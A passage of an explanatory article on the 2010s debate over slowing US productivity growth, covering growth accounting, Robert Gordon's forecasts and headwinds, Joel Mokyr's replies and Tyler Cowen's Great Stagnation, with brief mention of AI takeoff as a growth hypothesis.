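# The stagnation economics of the 2010s and the idea of an AI takeoff

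## What slowdown were economists trying to explain?

Output per hour of work in the United States grew fast from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, slowly for the next two decades, fast again from about 1995 to 2004, and slowly from then until the pandemic. In the 2010s economists began a long dispute about why growth had been so poor since 2004. Robert Gordon, Tyler Cowen and Lawrence Summers each argued that growth in rich countries had slowed for lasting reasons. The label "stagnationist" covers all three, although they disagreed about the reasons. In the same years a few economists, and some writers outside the profession, built models in which growth instead becomes many times faster as machines take over people's work, including research.

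### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. The most cited series covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and private households. This sector accounts for roughly 76 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025). The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson describes productivity growth as the speed limit on material living standards. People can only work so many hours, so income per person cannot keep rising for long unless each hour yields more.

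An hour of work can yield more for several reasons. The worker may have a better machine or more schooling, or the firm may have found a better way to use the same worker and the same machine. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate that last kind of gain. It is output divided by the combined input of capital and labour, and in growth rates the relation is

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

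where α is capital's share of total costs. Suppose that output grows 3 percent in a year, hours 1 percent and the capital stock 4 percent, that a third of costs go to capital, and that workers' skills stay the same. Labour productivity has grown 2 percent. Capital accounts for a third of 4, or 1.33 points of the growth in output, and labour for two thirds of 1, or 0.67 points. That leaves 1 point, which is TFP growth. So of the 2 percent rise in output per hour, half came from giving each hour more capital to work with and half from something else.

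Economists can't observe total factor productivity (TFP) directly. They calculate it as a residual, the growth in output that capital and labour don't account for, so it also includes any error in measuring those inputs, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Economists usually interpret TFP as technology and organisation. Moses Abramovitz, one of the first to calculate it, called it a "measure of our ignorance", a label that Jones (2015) repeats with approval in *The Facts of Economic Growth*.

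Jones calculates TFP differently. Firms buy some of their new capital only because better technology has made it worth buying, so he attributes that part to TFP and counts capital as a separate source of growth only when it grows faster than output. With the same data, his method puts TFP growth in the example economy at 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. By this method, TFP also accounts for 2.0 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in American output per hour between 1948 and 2013. The levels of his TFP figures and the official ones are therefore not comparable, though they rise and fall together.

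### What a percentage point is worth

Because growth compounds, economists argue over tenths of a percentage point. A quantity that doubles every T years grows at about 70/T percent a year, a rule that *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) uses for computer chips. The rule works well at low growth rates but badly at high ones (at 30 percent, it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years instead of 2.6), so the table uses the exact formula for doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate.

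| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 30 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 | 1.35 |
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.8 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 2.4 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | about 2,600 |

The whole stagnation debate was about growth rates between 1 and 3 percent a year. A generation ends up about a third richer than its parents at 1 percent growth and well over twice as rich at 3 percent. In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) estimate that US GDP at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion, or around a fifth, higher if productivity had grown as fast from 2005 to 2019 as it did from 1995 to 2004.

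The 30 percent row comes from the takeoff literature, where "explosive growth" usually means world output growing at about that rate or faster. This is at least ten times any growth rate in the stagnation debate, and after thirty years it would make output a thousand times larger than those rates would.

### The American record to 2019

An older tabulation by the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives growth in nonfarm business labour productivity up to 2008. The last row comes from *Productivity and Costs* and overlaps with the older tabulation by a year. The Bureau has since revised the older figures without changing the pattern.

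| Phase | Period | Labour productivity growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Postwar boom | 1947–1973 | 2.8 |
| First slowdown | 1973–1979 | 1.2 |
| First slowdown | 1979–1990 | 1.4 |
| First slowdown | 1990–1995 | 1.5 |
| Revival | 1995–2000 | 2.5 |
| Revival | 2000–2005 | 3.0 |
| Second slowdown | 2005–2008 | 1.7 |
| Second slowdown | 2007–2019 | 1.5 |

The postwar growth rate fell by about half after 1973 and did not recover for more than twenty years. Jones attributes the entire decline to the residual, total factor productivity (TFP). By his accounting, TFP growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 percent in 1973–1990, while the contribution of capital rose. Economists have argued about the cause ever since, but in his view they have not convincingly identified it. They therefore began the debate of the 2010s with the previous slowdown still unexplained.

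The revival of 1995 to 2004 coincided with the dot-com boom and the spread of information technology through business. It did not last, though it was large enough to persuade many people that the bad years were over. The slowdown that followed had a somewhat different make-up from that of the 1970s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour productivity growth in private nonfarm business fell from 2.7 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 percent in 2007–2019. TFP growth fell from 1.3 to 0.6 percent, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the drop. Most of the rest came from capital per hour worked, whose growth slowed from 3.4 to 1.8 percent a year. Workers' measured skills kept improving at about the old pace, so they do not explain the slowdown.

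Firms may have invested less in equipment because there was less new technology worth buying, or because they did not expect enough customers. Growth accounting cannot distinguish between these explanations because it divides growth into its immediate sources but does not identify what caused those sources to change.

Labour productivity growth had already dropped to 1.7 percent in 2005–2008, and some researchers, including the economist John Fernald, date the slowdown in TFP to about 2003. The financial crisis of 2008 therefore cannot have started the slowdown, although Jones thinks the recession explains much of the poor growth in output per hour after 2007. The slowdown also reached manufacturing, where the statistics are most reliable, so it was not confined to services that are hard to measure. Jones finds that TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6 percent a year before 2003 to 0.4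 percent after, a steeper fall than in business as a whole. Most other economies slowed too.

Just how bad the 2010s were depends on where one starts counting. Gordon and Sayed (2024) get 1.1 percent a year for 2010–2019, the slowest decade in the recorded history of the United States, whereas the official 1.5 percent starts from the business-cycle peak of 2007 and so takes in a jump in productivity during 2009 and 2010. Either figure is well below the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent. (Growth since the end of 2019 has been faster, at 2.3 percent.)

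Everyone in the debate also faced the difficulty that the trend in productivity growth is very hard to see at the time. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this the recognition problem. In the data that Williams (2026) reviews in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, growth over a single year swings between minus 2 and plus 7 percent, around an average of just over 2 percent, and statisticians keep revising the numbers afterwards. The President's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually through the 1970s, then cut it sharply in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. Professional forecasters were also several years late in recognizing the changes in trend of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s. So it is not surprising that a slowdown that began around 2004 became a major public controversy only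 in the next decade.

Williams also describes two postwar eras of growth at around 3 percent, with a rate of about 1.5 percent at other times. The slowdown after 2004 suggests that something went wrong only if 3 percent is the normal rate. Some economists instead treat 1.5 percent as normal and the dot-com years as a windfall. In their view, firms reorganised around computers once, collected the gain, and went back to the pace of the 1970s and 1980s.

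### Two percent a year since 1870

Over a longer span, the American economy looks much steadier. After inflation, GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Jones shows that growth averaged about 2 percent a year and changed little over time, from 1.76 percent between 1870 and 1929 to 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. Even the slowdown after 1973 was modest on this measure, with annual growth of 1.82 percent up to 1995, compared with 2.50 percent before. Output per person depends on how many people work as well as how much they produce in an hour, and a rising share of Americans in jobs offset part of the slowdown in hourly output.

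Economists built the main modern growth models, from Robert Solow's in 1956 onwards, to explain this regularity, so the models all have a long-run path on which output grows at a constant rate. The regularity is also a puzzle for anyone who expects a single technology to change the growth rate. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Jones suggests that growth may have held at 2 percent only because a new general purpose technology (one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions) appeared every few decades.

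Recent growth has fallen below its long-run trend. The Congressional Research Service calculates that GDP per person grew 1.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2024, compared with 2.4 percent from 1950 to 1999.

Growth was not constant before 1870. In Western Europe and the United States combined, income per person roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820. Jones gives growth of 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from then to 1900, and 1.94 percent over the following century. A forecaster who extends the past 150 years will predict 2 percent, or less if the recent weakness persists, but one who extends the past two thousand years has to take seriously the chance that the growth rate will rise again.

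An AI takeoff would be a rise of that sort, a self-reinforcing acceleration of technology or output caused by machines that do people's work, including research. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the central mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

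### Rival explanations

The economists who dominated the discussion in the 2010s were trying to explain why growth had fallen. Gordon argued that the great inventions behind earlier growth could happen only once. Cowen argued that rich countries had used up their easy gains and had not found new ones. Summers blamed weak demand, because households and firms wanted to save more than anyone wanted to invest, even at very low interest rates. Erik Brynjolfsson and several co-authors thought that the new digital technologies were as good as they looked, but that firms would need years to reorganise before they saw the benefits. Others suspected that the benefits had already arrived but were missing from the statistics, because so much of what the internet provides is free.

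The Congressional Research Service judges that several of these causes probably combined, which is quite possible as an account of the past shortfall. But the explanations have conflicting implications for what should happen next. If the statistics simply miss the output, the slowdown was smaller than it looked or didn't happen, and living standards rose faster than recorded. If the benefits are merely late, growth should pick up without any further breakthrough. If Gordon is right, waiting will not help. And if the problem is weak demand, a government could address it within a few years by spending more, but that would not produce the kind of inventions Gordon thought had run out.

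## Why did Robert Gordon think the great inventions could not be repeated?

Robert Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that the dot-com "new economy" would not match the inventions of the late nineteenth century. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) questioned the assumption, common among economists since Solow, that growth is continuous and will go on for ever. Income per person in Britain grew by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1300 and 1700. Growth in the leading economy (Britain until 1906, the United States afterwards) picked up after 1750, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has slowed since. Gordon thought that this rise and fall might be a single episode, and that a fairly short list of inventions accounted for it.

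### Three industrial revolutions

Gordon sorts the inventions into three clusters. The first industrial revolution, from about 1750 to 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing, along with the telephone, motion pictures and much of modern chemistry. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and led to the web and the mobile phone.

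Each cluster raises growth while people are still working out its uses. For the second cluster, this took about a century. Electricity led to lifts, household appliances and air conditioning, and the internal combustion engine led to lorries, suburbs, supermarkets, aeroplanes and interstate highways. By about 1970 Americans had put most of this in place. Only refinements remained, such as short-haul jets, suburban ring roads and central air conditioning in place of window units.

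Many of these gains could happen only once. The average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water ended that work for good. Travel speeds rose from that of a horse to the Boeing 707's 550 miles an hour in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Rooms that had been freezing in winter and stifling in summer reached a steady 22°C. The country went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Gordon (2014) made the argument more exact in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* by pointing out that some measures of progress have limits. The share of city homes with electricity and sewers cannot exceed 100 percent, and infant mortality, which dropped from about 20 percent to almost nothing between 1900 and 1950, cannot fall below zero.

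It is hard to dispute that each item on the list could happen only once, but the same is true of every invention, including those that kept growth going. The railway could replace the stagecoach only once, and growth continued because electricity and the internal combustion engine came afterwards. The once-only argument therefore explains why a cluster of inventions eventually stops adding to growth, but not why the next cluster should be smaller. For that, Gordon turned to the productivity record. His figures in the 2012 paper cover the whole economy, including government, so they differ a little from the business-sector figures given earlier.

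| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3 | Electricity, the engine, plumbing and their spin-offs |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 | Those gains run out, and computers are still a small part of the capital stock |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5 | The internet, the web and e-commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3 | The gains from the internet run out too |

The second industrial revolution supported fast growth for 81 years and the third for eight. Gordon argued that this was because the inventions since 1970 mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, whereas the earlier ones also changed food, housing, transport, health and physical work. Why computers did so little for measured productivity before 1996 is a separate puzzle, known as the Solow paradox.

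He then estimated how much of the lost ground computing had recovered. Gordon compared output per hour in 2012 with two hypothetical levels, all in 2005 dollars. If productivity had stayed on its 1972–96 trend, an hour of work would have produced $49.60. It actually produced $53.90, so the internet revival had added $4.30. If productivity had instead stayed on its 1948–72 trend, an hour would have produced $83.20, which is $33.60 more than on the slow trend. The share recovered is

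(53.90 − 49.60) / (83.20 − 49.60) = 4.30 / 33.60 ≈ 13 percent

Two of Gordon's choices make this figure low. First, his benchmark was 1948–72, when growth was unusually fast, at about 2.7 percent a year. If he had used his own average of 2.3 percent for 1891–1972, the lost level would have been about $71 and the share recovered would have been about a fifth. Second, he measured the revival against a slow trend that already includes whatever computers contributed before 1996. Gordon thinks growth from 1972 to 1996 would have been even weaker without them, so the 13 percent measures the internet boom and not computing as a whole. Still, no reasonable benchmark makes the revival look like a full replacement for what came before.

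### Gadgets or plumbing

Gordon also put the comparison to his audiences as a choice. Under option A, you keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but you can use nothing invented since. Under option B, you get everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but you carry your water in and your waste out, and at three in the morning on a rainy night you walk to an outhouse. People usually laughed, because the answer was so obviously A. (Gordon admitted that he had not tried it on a roomful of 15-year-olds.)

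Their answer is good evidence that people value one nineteenth-century invention more than ten years of portable devices, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. The choice compares the entire benefit of plumbing, which American cities took some forty years to install, with what a single decade added to an economy that already had computers. An audience in 1960 would probably have refused to give up its toilets for everything invented in the 1950s, even though productivity grew fast in that decade.

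The productivity statistics also leave out most of what makes option A attractive. GDP has never counted the full value of clean water or of children who survive. Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, makes this point and argues that the true slowdown is larger than the recorded one, because official figures missed more of the improvement before 1970 than after. This is a reasonable argument about living standards, but it depends on valuing things that have no market price, and the choice between gadgets and toilets can't be used to measure how much larger the slowdown would be.

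### The exercise in subtraction

The number that made the 2012 paper famous came from six "headwinds", forces that Gordon expected to keep growth below the pace innovation allowed, rather than from this history of inventions. He started from 1.8 percent a year, the growth of GDP per person from 1987 to 2007, and subtracted the effects of the headwinds. This assumed that innovation would keep contributing as much as it had in those two decades, which he considered generous because the period includes the internet boom.

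Gordon first accounted for demography. Women's move into paid work between 1965 and 1990 had raised the hours worked per person, and the retirement of the baby boomers was now lowering them, which reduced growth to 1.6 percent. He took off another 0.2 points for education, because the share of young Americans finishing high school had climbed from under 10 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent in 1970 and then stopped rising, and college had become much more expensive. That left a forecast of 1.4 percent growth in GDP per person.

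He then switched from measuring GDP per person to measuring the consumption of the bottom 99 percent of earners. Between 1993 and 2008 average household income had grown 1.3 percent a year, but the income of the bottom 99 percent had grown only 0.75 percent, so he subtracted about half a point for continued inequality, which left 0.9 percent. Competition from cheap foreign labour, through outsourcing and imports, lowered the rate to 0.7 percent, and higher energy taxes lowered it to 0.5 percent. Finally, households and governments would have to deal with their debts, and the resulting slower consumption, higher taxes and smaller benefits reduced growth to 0.2 percent a year.

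Gordon redid the sum in 2014, starting from the average of 2.0 percent for 1891–2007. He organised it around an identity:

output per person = output per hour × hours per person

A headwind can lower the first factor or the second, or change who receives the income without changing either factor. The table compares the two versions.

| Step | Points taken off, 2012 | Points taken off, 2014 | What it reduces |
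|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | (1.8 percent) | (2.0 percent) | |
| Weaker innovation since 1972 | none | 0.6 | Output per hour |
| Demography | 0.2 | 0.3 | Hours per person |
| Education | 0.2 | 0.2 | Output per hour |
| Inequality | 0.5 | 0.5 | The share of income going to the bottom 99 percent |
| Globalisation | 0.2 | no figure | Mainly wages in the middle of the distribution |
| Energy and environment | 0.2 | no figure | Mainly what households have left after energy costs |
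| Debt | 0.3 | 0.2 | Income after taxes and benefits |
| Final rate | (0.2 percent) | (0.2 percent) | |

None of the six headwinds concerns innovation, and only education plainly lowers output per hour. In *No More Growth?*, a reply to the 2012 version, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this its main complaint about the second half of the paper. It pointed out that an ageing population reduces total output without making an hour of work less productive, and that public debt affects what people can consume after tax. Forecasting that most Americans' incomes will stagnate is different from forecasting that productivity will. The objection is correct, and it matters for anyone who reads the 0.2 percent as a prediction about technology. Only the 2014 version includes a deduction for innovation, which accounts for a third of the fall.

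By then Gordon had largely accepted the distinction. He complained that his subtitle, "Faltering Innovation Confronts the Six Headwinds", had led readers to focus on the wrong half of the argument. In his view innovation had already faltered around 1972, so he needed only to assume that the next forty years would be like the previous forty.

Gordon chose his final growth figure of 0.2 percent for what he called "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700, and he said that the particular numbers didn't matter. The 2012 exercise therefore shows that plausible deductions can produce a medieval growth rate, but the later deductions rest on little evidence. Two years later he dropped the deductions for globalisation and energy, but he also used a higher starting point and added a deduction for innovation, and he reached the same figure. By then he had also consulted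 William Nordhaus, whose climate model implied that three degrees of warming over seventy years would reduce growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. The comparison with medieval Britain also mixes two measures, since the British figure is for average income and Gordon's is for what the bottom 99 percent can spend.

Gordon has since lowered his estimate of the largest headwind, rising inequality. The think tank ITIF objected in *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014) that the usual figures exaggerate the rise because they leave out employer-paid benefits and ignore the fall in household size. Later data partly support this objection. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Gordon used new estimates that count all of national income, including taxes and government benefits. In these estimates, the gap between average income growth and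 that of the bottom 90 percent was 0.33 points a year for 1970–2014 and 0.25 points since 2000, compared with the half point he had subtracted before.

### The forecast to 2040

Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* describes the "special century" from 1870 to 1970 and ends with a forecast for 2015–2040, which he summarised in *Off Its Pinnacle*. This forecast is more useful than the exercise in subtraction because it starts from productivity and covers a specific period.

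Gordon divided the years since 1970 into three intervals and excluded the middle one, 1994–2004, when output per hour grew 2.26 percent a year. Growth in the other two averaged 1.38 percent. He subtracted 0.18 points for education to get a forecast of 1.20 percent a year for output per hour. He expected hours per person to fall, so his forecast for output per person was lower, at 0.80 percent. He then subtracted 0.4 points for inequality and 0.1 points for future tax rises or benefit cuts, which left the median person's disposable income growing at 0.3 percent a year. From 1920 to 2014, the corresponding rates were 2.26 percent for output per hour, 2.11 percent for output per person and 1.69 percent for median disposable income.

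Gordon discounted the decade of strong growth around the late 1990s because he thought businesses could replace paper, card catalogues and typewriters with networked computers only once. Offices in 2016 used much the same equipment as in 2005, and shops had changed little since the arrival of bar-code scanners and big-box stores. In his 2014 paper, he also argued that the late 1990s were exceptional in other ways. The price of computing equipment, adjusted for performance, fell 15 percent in 1998 but barely 1 percent in 2012. Growth in manufacturing capacity reached about 7 percent a year in the late 1990s and turned negative by 2011.

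Leaving out the good decade has only a small effect on the forecast. Including it would raise average growth since 1970 to about 1.6 percent and the forecast from 1.2 to about 1.4 percent. In 2014 Gordon did include it in his baseline, and he predicted 1.3 percent. All of these forecasts depend mainly on the assumption that the future will resemble the years since 1970 rather than the eighty years before them.

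Gordon's forecast already included gains from robotics, artificial intelligence (AI), big data, 3-D printing and driverless vehicles. He expected them to raise productivity by 1.2 percent a year, which would make an hour of work 35 percent more productive in 2040 than in 2015. He thought they would affect productivity over those 25 years roughly as computers had for most of the previous 45. So progress in AI would count against his forecast only if it raised productivity growth well above 1.2 percent a year and kept it there.

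Gordon gave his reasons for expecting no more than this in the 2014 paper, where he went through the candidates one at a time. Baxter, a $25,000 factory robot that had attracted attention on television, did not impress him, because General Motors had introduced industrial robots in 1961 and Baxter still had to stand in one place. No robot could combine a delivery driver's tasks of driving, finding the parcel and remembering which porch to leave it on. Companies used big data mostly to take customers from each other, which adds little to total output. A driverless car would let its passenger answer e-mail on the way to work, a small gain compared with the invention of the car.

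### Taller ladders

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who is Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and won a Nobel prize in 2025, became his best-known opponent. People who shared Gordon's view often said that inventors had already picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr replied in a 2013 VoxEU column that science builds taller ladders. He also rejected the idea that an invention settles a human need for good. He argued that a new technique usually creates a problem that calls for another invention, so the list of things worth inventing does not simply get shorter.

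Mokyr's *Building Taller Ladders* (2018) describes science and technology as reinforcing each other. Technology gives scientists better instruments, the instruments let them understand more of nature, and that understanding makes new technology possible. Louis Pasteur could not have worked out the germ theory of disease without the improved microscopes of the 1820s. Researchers today have DNA sequencers, very fast computers and instant search through much of what anyone has written. On this view, computers may have their main effect through research, long after they have finished changing office work. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), Mokyr added that the fruit higher up the tree may also be of better quality.

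Mokyr's mechanism counters the claim that good inventions are a fixed stock by giving a reason for new clusters to keep coming, which Gordon's once-only argument lacks. But it does not establish how fast productivity will grow. Better tools might raise productivity growth to 3 percent, or they might be just enough to hold it at 1.2 percent while discoveries become harder. Mokyr's appeal to history has a similar gap. He told Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* in November 2026 that there was "no evidence whatsoever that people will ever run out of ideas", but Gordon had never forecast that they would. Gordon disputes how much the ideas add to output per hour.

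Gordon tried to quantify Mokyr's optimism. Mokyr had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean fifty years. Productivity had grown about 2 percent a year since 1865, so it would have to grow 6 percent a year to produce the same cumulative change in a third of the time, which he thought absurd. The arithmetic is right, but Gordon chose the fifty years. Over a hundred years the required rate is 3 percent, only slightly above the 2.8 percent he reports for 1920–70. Mokyr also doubts that measured productivity captures what new technology achieves, so he would not accept it as the measure.

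ITIF instead challenged Gordon's best example of a gain that could happen only once, which was air travel. Gordon had pointed out that planes stopped getting faster in 1958. ITIF replied that aviation productivity still grew about 2 percent a year from 1973 to 2001, which is one reason flying became affordable. More generally, the think tank accused Gordon of counting only changes in the form of things, such as tall buildings and fast cars, and overlooking changes in how an industry works. Its reply to the air travel example is a good one, because the cost of moving a passenger could keep falling after speed reached its limit, and cost is closer to what productivity measures.

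The think tank's own example is less convincing. It calculated that if self-driving cars and better traffic control cut commuting times by 30 percent, the average worker would save 68 working weeks over a lifetime, enough to raise output by 3.3 percent if workers spent all of that time working. But this is a one-time gain. Spread over 25 years, it would add about 0.13 percentage points to annual growth, raising Gordon's 1.2 percent to 1.33 percent.

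ITIF also quoted the economist F. M. Scherer, who said that for centuries people have admired recent inventions and concluded, always wrongly, that the most important ones had already been made. Gordon knew of such errors, and his 2012 paper repeats several famous ones, including a Western Union memo of 1876 that dismissed the telephone. In 2014 he replied that people can often see the future of technology decades ahead. Jules Verne described cars with gas combustion engines in 1863. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals and photographs sent by wire, though it also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. The New York World's Fair of 1939–40 displayed television, superhighways and air-conditioned homes. Gordon thought that if current forecasters could offer only small robots and driverless cars, their list compared badly with what an attentive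 person could have foreseen in 1875.

Gordon chose these examples knowing how things turned out, so we can't use them to judge how often such forecasts succeed. He acknowledged that nobody at the World's Fair foresaw the computer, which he regards as the basis of the third industrial revolution. That omission weakens his argument more than the successful predictions support it. A list of the inventions people can already imagine gives at best a lower limit on what will arrive.

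### More patents, slower growth

By 2018 Gordon faced a more awkward version of the objection, since inventors seemed busier than ever. The number of U.S. patents issued rose 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, compared with 24.2 percent in the previous decade and an average of 17.4 percent per decade from 1956 to 1996. Yet output per hour grew only about 1 percent a year in 2006–2016, the slowest growth of any decade on record at the time. Gordon described the pace of innovation as "frenetic" and denied having said that everything important had been invented. He questioned only how much the new inventions affected productivity.

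Gordon gave two main reasons why newer inventions had a weak effect. First, important ideas had become harder to find. Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues indicated that doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace took about 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and most new medicines treated fairly rare conditions. Second, newer inventions affected less of the economy. The digital revolution had transformed office procedures everywhere, but that change was largely complete by about 2006, and digital technology had done much less for construction, mining, transport, education or health care. Even solar panels reduce only the labour needed to generate electricity, not the labour needed to distribute it and repair the lines.

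Evidence from other countries gave Gordon's argument some support. Annual growth in output per hour fell from 1.50 percent in 1996–2006 to 0.55 percent in 2006–2016 in Western Europe, and from 2.47 to 1.45 percent in Japan and four other rich East Asian economies. American schools and inequality cannot explain those declines. A worldwide weakening in the effect of innovation could, but so could the financial crisis, which also reached all of these economies.

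Gordon gave smaller roles to two other explanations for the slowdown, weak investment and bad statistics. Net investment had fallen from 3.45 percent of the business capital stock in 1950–86 to 1.50 percent in 2010–15, which must have slowed productivity growth. But firms invest less when the labour force grows slowly and when new technology offers them little, so he treated weak investment as partly a result of the slowdown. He also doubted that bad statistics had created the slowdown, because measurement would have had to get worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006, yet statistical methods had been fairly constant.

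The 2018 paper also contains Gordon's fullest early treatment of AI, which he expected to replace jobs in a steady, "evolutionary" way. He pointed out that machines had already been replacing workers for at least two decades through voice menus, online booking and book recommendations. Business leaders in a McKinsey survey reported that big data and advanced analytics had so far changed their revenue or costs by less than one percent. At a Pentagon robotics contest in 2015, the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores that take a person five or ten minutes, such as climbing steps and turning a valve. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had predicted in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within twenty years, but the economy added 10.1 million jobs in the next four years.

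These observations were fair evidence about the machines of the time, and they counted heavily against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. They are weaker support for a forecast of the next 25 years, which also requires assuming that machines will keep improving at about the pace of the previous two decades. Gordon's examples are also all machines that take over existing tasks in offices, shops, clinics and warehouses. None of them does research, as the machines in Good's intelligence explosion would have to. If machines could do researchers' work, the rising cost of finding ideas, one of Gordon's two reasons for slow growth, might not hold growth back in the same way.

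## What did Tyler Cowen mean by a great stagnation?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reached a diagnosis much like Gordon's, but he expected the slowdown to end. He published *The Great Stagnation* in January 2011, the year before Gordon's paper, as a four-dollar e-book of about 15,000 words. In its subtitle, he blamed America's trouble on having eaten all the "low-hanging fruit" and predicted an eventual recovery.

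Cowen used "stagnation" to mean slow growth rather than no growth. In an interview for *National Review*, he told Shaffer (2011) that the living standards of an average American household had doubled every generation from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s, and had since risen at a rate "not much more than zero". The economist David Henderson, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, complained that he could find no definition of stagnation in it.

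### Land, inventions and clever children

By "low-hanging fruit," Cowen meant gains that a country can get easily but only once, and he named three kinds. Settlers had fertile land for little or nothing until the end of the nineteenth century. Households then acquired electricity, cars, radios and flush toilets, and growth from that source had to slow once almost every home had them. Finally, the country had many bright children with little schooling. Schools had since reached most of them, and the share finishing high school had slipped from its peak of about 80 percent, which Gordon also noted, to about 74 percent. College attendance had risen from a quarter of one percent in 1900 to 40 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Cowen thought that the students schools brought in early in the twentieth century were often brilliant, while those still missing out are harder to teach and gain less from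 schooling.

In *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, Cowen (2011) illustrated the argument with his own family. He recalled that his grandmother, born in 1905, saw the arrival of most of the things that make a modern home, whereas he had seen no comparable improvement since his birth in 1962. Paul Solman's PBS television report, *The Great Stagnation*, showed Cowen in his kitchen, where the sink, oven, stove and electricity would all have been common in the 1930s. He also had a microwave, which was newer, but he hardly used it.

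Of Cowen's three kinds of low-hanging fruit, land is the least convincing. Europe ran out of spare land long ago and still grew well for two centuries, as Mother Jones pointed out, while Brazil had plenty and for a long time grew poorly. Henderson added that rent fell from between 6 and 8 percent of American national income in the first decade of the twentieth century to 2.2 percent in 2009, so land has become less important to the economy. The timing is also wrong, since by Cowen's account the free land was gone by about 1900, and the fastest growth came afterwards. Education is much more convincing, even to Henderson, and is the part of Cowen's argument that overlaps most with Gordon's.

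To measure the pace of invention, Cowen relied partly on Jonathan Huebner, a Pentagon physicist who divided the number of innovations in each year by population. This ratio peaked in 1873 and then fell by about 60 percent. Henderson replied that world population had quadrupled since then, so the number of innovations per year had risen by 60 percent (0.4 × 4 = 1.6), and that an idea can benefit everyone however many people there are. Henderson was right that dividing by population understates progress. But Huebner's count doesn't show whether each innovation raises output by a fixed percentage, in which case growth should have sped up, or by a fixed amount, in which case percentage growth slows as the economy gets bigger.

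Cowen also cited Charles Jones's estimate that 80 percent of growth between 1950 and 1993 came from applying previously discovered ideas, in a way that would be hard to repeat. Henderson replied only that nobody can know the future, which is a weak answer to the best evidence in this part of the book.

The journalist Ezra Klein's review, *The Great Stagnation* (2011), warmly recommended the book, but he thought it contained too little data to establish how much of the slowdown came from a lack of innovation. Bayesian Investor's *The Great Stagnation* (2018) was less kind and compared the book to a couple of blog posts. Gordon's 2016 book supplies much of the missing history, with more than 750 pages, according to MIT Technology Review, on what electrification, appliances, subways and antibiotics did for Americans. It documents the size of those gains very well, but it can't establish that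 inventors had run short of easy ways to produce more like them.

### The evidence from median income

Cowen's main statistical evidence was median family income, the inflation-adjusted income of the family in the middle of the distribution. He wrote that it would have been over $90,000 by the time of the book if it had kept growing at its earlier postwar rate. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy compared median family income with GDP per family, in figures that Asymptosis' *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution* reproduces.

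| Growth, percent a year | 1947–1973 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Median family income | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Median family income was $64,000 in 2007. Kenworthy calculates that it would have been about $90,000 if it had kept pace with GDP per family. If it had instead kept growing at its own postwar rate of 2.7 percent, it would have been about $126,000, so $90,000 is too low for the comparison Cowen described. The gap between $64,000 and $90,000 arose because middle-income families fell behind the average, which need not have anything to do with technology.

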